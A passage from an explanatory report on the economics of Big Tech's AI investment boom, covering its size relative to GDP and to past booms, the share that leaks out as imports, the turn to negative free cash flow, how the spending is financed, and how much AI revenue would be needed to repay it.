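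The telecom figure covers only part of the 1990s boom, because other companies were also buying large amounts of computers and software. The Bloomberg Opinion column argued in October 2025 that total technology investment had risen much more in the 1990s than AI had added so far, though it said this could change. It put AI investment at 1.2–1.3% of GDP. Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2026 is about half a percentage point higher, so the column's comparison is now weaker.

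Comparing peak years can also mislead, because it ignores how long the spending lasted. Railroad construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, according to Ahamed, despite repeated booms and busts. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. It considers this normal for a major technology, since earlier build-outs peaked at 2–5%. On that forecast, AI would match the railroads' average in 2027, but it would have to stay at that level for two decades to match the whole build-out.

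Railroad beds, highways and fiber-optic cables can remain useful for decades. When the telecom sector crashed in 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of their fiber-optic lines, but much of the unused cable could still carry later traffic. Servers, which account for most of what the four companies buy, last about six years, so a given share of GDP spent on AI leaves behind less lasting infrastructure than the same share spent on railroads.

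The present boom ranks higher by speed. Apollo finds that data center construction's share of GDP has risen faster and by more than that of housing or telecom did, though housing reached a higher share. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, places the AI build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history. In the paper's model, companies compete in a race whose winner takes most of the market, which leads them to invest more than the benefit to society justifies. The same could be true of the railroads and telecom companies, which also built competing networks.

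### Why the spending adds less to US growth

Dividing the four companies' spending by US GDP gives only a rough sense of scale because much of that spending takes place in other countries. Goldman Sachs tries to correct for this by starting with analysts' 2026 forecast of $794 billion for large American cloud companies and subtracting what they spent in 2022, on the view that nearly all the growth since then is for AI. It then adds other companies in the AI business and uses the locations of announced projects to estimate the US share. This puts AI investment at $581 billion in the United States, about $200 billion below the analysts' forecast, and about $1 trillion worldwide, about $200 billion above it.

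Goldman Sachs acknowledges that some of its assumptions are hard to verify. The 2022 baseline is one of the weaker ones, because Amazon's spending that year included tens of billions of dollars for warehouses and deliveries. Amazon has since increased that spending, and the method counts the increase as AI spending. But two separate checks, using companies' profits and official investment and trade data, gave similar totals.

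Imports also widen the gap between spending and growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. If a company in Virginia buys $100 million of servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so the purchase adds only $30 million to American GDP.

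In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga examined investment in computers, related equipment and software in the first three quarters of 2025. Purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in those quarters. But Asian companies make most of the chips, and much server assembly takes place outside the United States. Imports of servers almost doubled from a year earlier, mostly from Mexico and Vietnam.

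The table shows how much technology investment added to growth after subtracting technology imports, compared with consumer spending. All figures are annualized, and the last two columns are in percentage points:

| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth | From technology investment, less imports | From consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | −0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| April–June | 3.8% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
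| July–September | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Before imports are subtracted, technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter, well above the contribution from consumer spending. This may explain why Quartz reported that growth in AI spending had contributed more than consumers in some quarters. After imports are subtracted, consumer spending contributed more in all three quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues put technology's share of growth over the nine months at around 20%, though their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%.

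That is still a large contribution from a category that makes up about 4% of GDP. The category also includes ordinary office computers and software, so AI's own contribution must be smaller. Carpinelli and colleagues say that official statistics could also understate the contribution, because they may record some GPU servers as running costs instead of investment and miss some of the income that American chip designers earn from hardware made abroad.

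Carpinelli and colleagues also cite estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. The world total includes Chinese companies' data centers, so the four companies probably have more than half of their own capacity in the United States. Microsoft, for instance, planned to make more than half of its fiscal 2025 investment there.

The midpoint of the October guidance for 2026 is $314 billion more than the companies spent in 2025, or about 1% of American GDP. As a rough estimate, if half of the increase goes to projects in the United States, and half of that US spending pays for imports, it would add $79 billion to American GDP, or about 0.25%. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because the companies may build more than half of their new capacity in the United States. But part of the increase reflects higher component prices, which add nothing to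 growth after inflation.

Investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, their direct contribution to growth would fall to zero. A decline would subtract from growth, although fewer imports would soften the effect. Apollo estimates that the data center boom's share of GDP is rising by 0.85 percentage points a year and warns that it could fall as quickly. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and Apollo attributes the severity of the 2007–09 recession to that fall. Telecom investment fell less after 2000, and the recession that came with it was much milder.

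## How the four companies pay for it and what it has earned

In 2025, each of the four companies produced more cash than it spent on property and equipment. In the quarter to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more cash than their businesses brought in, while Microsoft had cash left over. The companies are making up the difference with bonds, new shares, leases and partners' money. Their cloud revenue is growing quickly, but most of the equipment is too new to show whether it will pay for itself.

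The table covers July to September 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and capex follows each company's own definition:

| Company | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue growth | Contracts beyond capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | about 42 | about −34 | 39% | – |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 103% | 924 in purchases, 152 in leases and other obligations |
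| Meta | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | no cloud business | 183 in leases (March) |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 48–63 | about 19 | 48% (Azure) | – |

Amazon and Microsoft also have large contracts of this kind, but these are shown as dashes because they are harder to compare with the others.

Amazon's quarterly operating cash flow is calculated from its twelve-month totals. The total rose from $161.4 billion for the twelve months ending in June to $168.3 billion for the twelve months ending in September, so third-quarter cash flow was $6.9 billion higher than the $35.5 billion of a year earlier. Meta's free cash flow is from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026), and adding back its capex gives its operating cash flow.

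The figures for Microsoft are estimates. Platformonomics calculates that the four companies' trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell by $88 billion between June and September. The other three account for about $81 billion of that, which leaves a drop of about $7 billion at Microsoft from $25.7 billion a year earlier. The estimate of Microsoft's operating cash flow is a wide range because its cash payments have recently been $1 billion to $16 billion below its capex.

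### When spending overtook cash flow

Epoch AI projected this crossing from data up to March 2026. It added up the cash flows of the four companies and Oracle and fitted a growth curve to each total, starting in the second quarter of 2023. Cash capex had grown by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. Capex as a share of cash flow was therefore rising by about 38% a year:

1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38

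At that rate, a company that spends half of its operating cash flow on capex will spend all of it a little over two years later. The four companies spent about half in 2024, and Epoch AI's curves for the five companies' capex and operating cash flow meet around the third quarter of 2026.

The results fit that date. Free cash flow in the third quarter adds up to about −$26 billion for the four companies, and Oracle would make the total lower still, because its capex already exceeded its operating cash flow in the spring. The projections for individual companies were less accurate:

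| Company | Projected crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About when Epoch AI made the projection | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 and over twelve months |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

Alphabet's capex overtook its operating cash flow early partly because of bad luck. Rijo reports that operating cash flow fell 13% in the third quarter, although operating income rose 30%. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software and put $3.2 billion into inventory, mostly because it now sells TPU systems. Without those two payments, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion. Capex had also grown 114% in a year, much faster than the 70% trend, so it would probably have overtaken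 operating cash flow in 2026 anyway.

Epoch AI calls its curves simple extrapolations. Starting the cash flow curve at a different date moves the date when capital spending overtakes cash flow to between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash around the holidays. The companies' combined free cash flow could therefore turn positive again for a quarter. The curves also leave out any extra cash the new data centers may produce, which is the main point in dispute.

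Twelve-month totals remove the seasonal effect. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, and Alphabet's fell by 73% to $19.7 billion. The two accounted for about three quarters of the decline. Microsoft and Meta together produced about $85 billion.

Microsoft's results stood out, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders. Some of that divide comes from Microsoft's use of finance leases to acquire capacity, which barely reduce free cash flow. It took on about $28 billion of these leases in the year to June.

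### Bonds, new shares, leases and partners

A company whose capex exceeds its operating cash flow can draw on its savings, borrow, sell shares or let someone else own the building. The four companies have done all of these. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Source of money | Company and period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, autumn 2025 | about 70 |
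| Bonds | Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 28.7 |
| New shares | Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 12.4 |
| Buybacks not made | Alphabet, third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | about 11.5 |
| New finance leases | Microsoft, year to June 2026 | 28 |
| New operating leases | Amazon, year to June 2026 | 24.9 |
| Partners' share of development costs | Meta, for Hyperion and El Paso | 32.8 |

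The amounts cover different periods, and Amazon's leases include warehouses and shops, so a sum of the column would mean little.

In autumn 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, Amazon $15 billion and Alphabet about $25 billion. Alphabet kept borrowing, and its long-term debt rose by about 479% in the year to September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). That implies an increase from about $22 billion to $125 billion. Alphabet can afford this debt because interest at an assumed rate of 5% would be a little over $6 billion a year, about 4% of operating income at the third quarter's rate.

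Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from notes and shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall. It will need some of that money soon, because its guidance implies $63–73 billion of capex in the fourth quarter, and its businesses produced about $52 billion in cash in the same quarter of 2025.

Alphabet has stopped buying back its shares and is now selling new ones, a more striking change than its debt. A year earlier, it was buying back about $11.5 billion of its shares in a quarter. The swing from buying to selling is about $24 billion. Amazon had no buybacks to cut because it stopped them in 2022.

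Meta plans a new class of non-voting shares, which would raise cash and leave Zuckerberg in control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Meta told shareholders in a filing that it might need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. If Meta increased its share count by 10%, each existing share's claim on profit would fall by about 9%.

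Gains on AI investments raise profit without bringing in cash. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Amazon can't pay for chips with that gain unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

### More than $3 trillion of contracts

The companies have also signed contracts for equipment, energy and buildings that they haven't yet received. Five large technology companies, presumably the four and Oracle, have more than $3 trillion of these commitments. That is about four times what the four companies plan to spend on capex in 2026.

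Alphabet accounts for close to a third of the total. At the end of September 2026 it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started, including $130.5 billion for data center and energy leases. The two sums come to $1.08 trillion, and some of the contracts run past 2031.

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion in three months to reach $811 billion in June, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In July the company raised its 2026 capex forecast by only $15 billion, so nearly all of the new commitments must be for later years or for things that don't count as capex.

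About $200.7 billion of the June total was short-term, which normally means due within a year. If the same share, about a quarter, of the September total is short-term, Alphabet has to pay about $229 billion in the next twelve months. Its operating cash flow over the past twelve months was $179.5 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the commitments include electricity and content licenses, which the company already deducts when calculating operating cash flow. Even so, Alphabet has committed to spending that its businesses don't yet cover.

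The $3 trillion overlaps with the capex forecasts, so adding them would count some spending twice. Where the companies can't cancel an order, they have lost the protection against overbuilding that Hood described.

Alphabet has a further $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. It pays only if the tenants of those data centers fail to pay. Tenants are most likely to miss payments when demand for AI is weak, which is when Alphabet's own data centers would also be earning less.

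### Demand, cloud growth and signed orders

Executives at all three cloud companies report more demand than they can serve. Jassy said customers take up new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it. In July 2026, Pichai said Google was still short of supply. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told analysts in October that "extraordinary" demand was coming from banks and other businesses as well as AI laboratories.

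These are sellers describing their own market, so revenue is a better test. The table shows the three cloud businesses in the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's orders are for all its commercial products and date from December 2025:

| Business | Revenue | Growth | Increase over a year | Unfilled orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 13 | 578 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 11 | 625 |
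| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 16 | 568 |
| Total | 109.9 | 56% | 39 | |

Cloud growth has sped up as capacity has arrived, as one would expect if a shortage had been holding it back. Google Cloud grew by 63% in the first quarter, 82% in the second and 103% in the third. AWS has grown faster in each of the last six quarters, according to 鲍. A surplus would more likely have led to slower growth and price cuts.

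Google Cloud's growth rate is flattering, however, because sales of complete TPU systems contributed meaningfully to it. Customers who buy a system pay for it once, rather than every quarter as they would if they rented it. The $31 billion in quarterly revenue that Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* is therefore less dependable than the same amount of rental income.

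As AWS's revenue grew, its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, or from about 35% to 39% of sales. But its operating income has fallen relative to the property it uses. AWS earned $24.6 billion in 2023 and held $72.7 billion of property at the end of that year, a return of 34%. In 2025 it earned $45.6 billion on $190.1 billion of property, a return of 24%. Part of the fall comes from equipment that had only just arrived or wasn't yet running, so the return may recover, although Amazon is still adding more equipment.

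Signed orders are the strongest part of the case for the spending. AWS's $578 billion in orders equals more than three years of its revenue at the current rate, and Alphabet's $567.7 billion equals more than four and a half years of Google Cloud's. But Alphabet's own purchase commitments are nearly twice its orders, and it expects Search, YouTube and new customers to use the rest.

Meta has no cloud orders, so its case for the spending depends on advertising. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter and charged 14% more for each. Its advertising revenue rose by about $13 billion, as much as AWS's revenue did. Meta credits AI with improving its recommendations and advertising systems, though a strong advertising market would also raise prices.

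Google's search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, which means that people are using the AI features but Google is earning less from each additional search. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after these results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of the loss in market value that day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, more than twice the company's planned capex for the year.

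Executives also argue that building too little would be a bigger mistake than building too much. Pichai made this argument in July 2024, and Zuckerberg and Jassy have made versions of it since. It was easier to accept when the companies paid from spare cash. Excess capacity would cost them more as they borrow more and commit to more spending in advance.

### A few customers, short-lived chips and rising costs

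A few AI labs account for a large part of the signed orders. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that about 45% of its $625 billion in signed orders, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. Anthropic's commitment of at least $110 billion equals about 19% of AWS's orders. Alphabet's orders nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, rising by more than $200 billion, which probably required a few very large contracts.

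The laboratories rely partly on investors to pay for computing, and some of those investors are the companies that rent them computers. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet's orders include a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The companies also buy from each other. Amazon named Meta and Oracle among AWS's new customers in October, so some of AWS's orders are probably commitments made by other large technology companies. If the laboratories could no longer raise money, orders would shrink at several of the four companies at once.

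Ordinary businesses, not just AI laboratories, are using more of the capacity. Fortune 500 companies spend nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, as they did a year ago. Amazon doesn't disclose the amount, so the increase may still be small in dollars. Nobody outside the four companies can tell how much of the capacity would remain in use without the AI laboratories.

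The equipment also wears out quickly. Chips installed in 2026 will need replacing around 2032, and part of each year's capex will then only maintain what the companies already have.

Most of the cost of the 2026 equipment has yet to reach profit. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% from a year earlier, but its capex was six times as large. Suppose its capex stays at $51.4 billion a quarter for six years, that 65% of it still buys servers and networking equipment lasting six years, and that the rest buys buildings lasting 20 years on average. Leaving aside the buildings it already owns, its quarterly depreciation at the end would be:

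Servers and networking: $33.4 billion

Buildings: $18.0 billion × 6 ÷ 20 = $5.4 billion

Total: $38.8 billion

That is $30 billion more than now, or about three-quarters of the $40.6 billion in operating income for the third quarter, and it assumes that capex stops growing. Alphabet's revenue would have to rise enough to cover the increase. Quarterly revenue is rising quickly, by about $25 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. One or two more years of similar growth would cover the extra depreciation before counting other costs, and six would cover it easily.

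Competition could still take away much of the return if the companies are overbuilding, as in the race the Bank for International Settlements modeled. Jassy expects six to eight AI models of similar quality to be in use within two or three years, with most businesses using several. That should help AWS, which rents out many of them, but would also make it easier for customers to switch to the cheapest provider.

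There is some evidence of such a race. Jassy argues that Amazon must invest to stay ahead, and 凤凰网 reports that Google is taking customers from AWS and Azure. So far there is little evidence of the damage it could do, since all three businesses are growing faster and AWS's profit margin has widened. But prices usually fall after a shortage ends, so margins earned during the shortage are a poor guide to later ones.

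### How much revenue would pay for the equipment

A rough calculation shows how much AI revenue the four companies need. It starts with an estimate of what they have spent on AI, using Goldman Sachs' method of counting nearly all spending above the 2022 level. With 2022 at $159 billion including leases, the amounts in billions of dollars are:

| Year | Capital spending | Above the 2022 level |
|---|---|---|
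| 2024 | 251 | 92 |
| 2025 | 416 | 257 |
| 2026 (midpoint of October guidance) | 730 | 571 |
| Total | | 920 |

The other assumptions are as follows:

- Servers and networking equipment account for 65% of the spending and last six years.
- Buildings account for 35% and last 20 years.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year.
- Running costs, such as electricity and staff, take 40% of revenue. AWS's total costs, including depreciation, were 61% of revenue in the third quarter, so this is plausible.

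The yearly sum that repays an investment with a return *r* over *n* years is its cost multiplied by *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). At 10%, this comes to 23.0% of the cost for servers and 11.7% for buildings:

Servers: $598 billion × 23.0% = $137 billion

Buildings: $322 billion × 11.7% = $38 billion

Revenue needed: ($137 billion + $38 billion) ÷ 0.6 = $292 billion a year

Goldman Sachs estimates yearly AI revenue at about $300 billion, almost exactly this amount. The match is less reassuring than it looks. If the estimate covers the whole industry, some of the money goes to other companies, and the four would be short of a 10% return. Other assumptions also change the result considerably:

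| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $292 billion |
| No return, only the money back | $193 billion |
| Running costs of 30% of revenue | $250 billion |
| Running costs of 50% of revenue | $350 billion |
| Return of 15% | $349 billion |
| Servers last four years | $377 billion |
| 2027 spending of $1.05 trillion added | $575 billion |

The four companies would need about two thirds of the $300 billion just to recover their money, without any return. The calculation requires equipment bought late in 2026 to earn a full year's revenue at once, which raises the total, but it leaves out data centers that the companies rent under operating leases, which lowers it.

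Cloud revenue is a second check. Under these assumptions, each dollar of capex must bring in about 32 cents of revenue a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $526 billion on capex in the year to September 2026. Their cloud revenue in the third quarter was running about $157 billion a year higher than twelve months before, or about 30 cents for each dollar of capex. Some of the capex went to warehouses, Search and YouTube, so the cloud equipment alone probably brought in more per dollar, but some of the new revenue came from ordinary computing rather than AI.

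If the companies spend as much in 2027 as analysts forecast, the annual revenue needed would nearly double, rising by about $283 billion. If the three cloud businesses grew by 56% again, their revenue would rise by about $245 billion. Meta's advertising, Google's own services and software sold with AI features would have to supply the rest and make up for any part of the $245 billion that doesn't come from AI.
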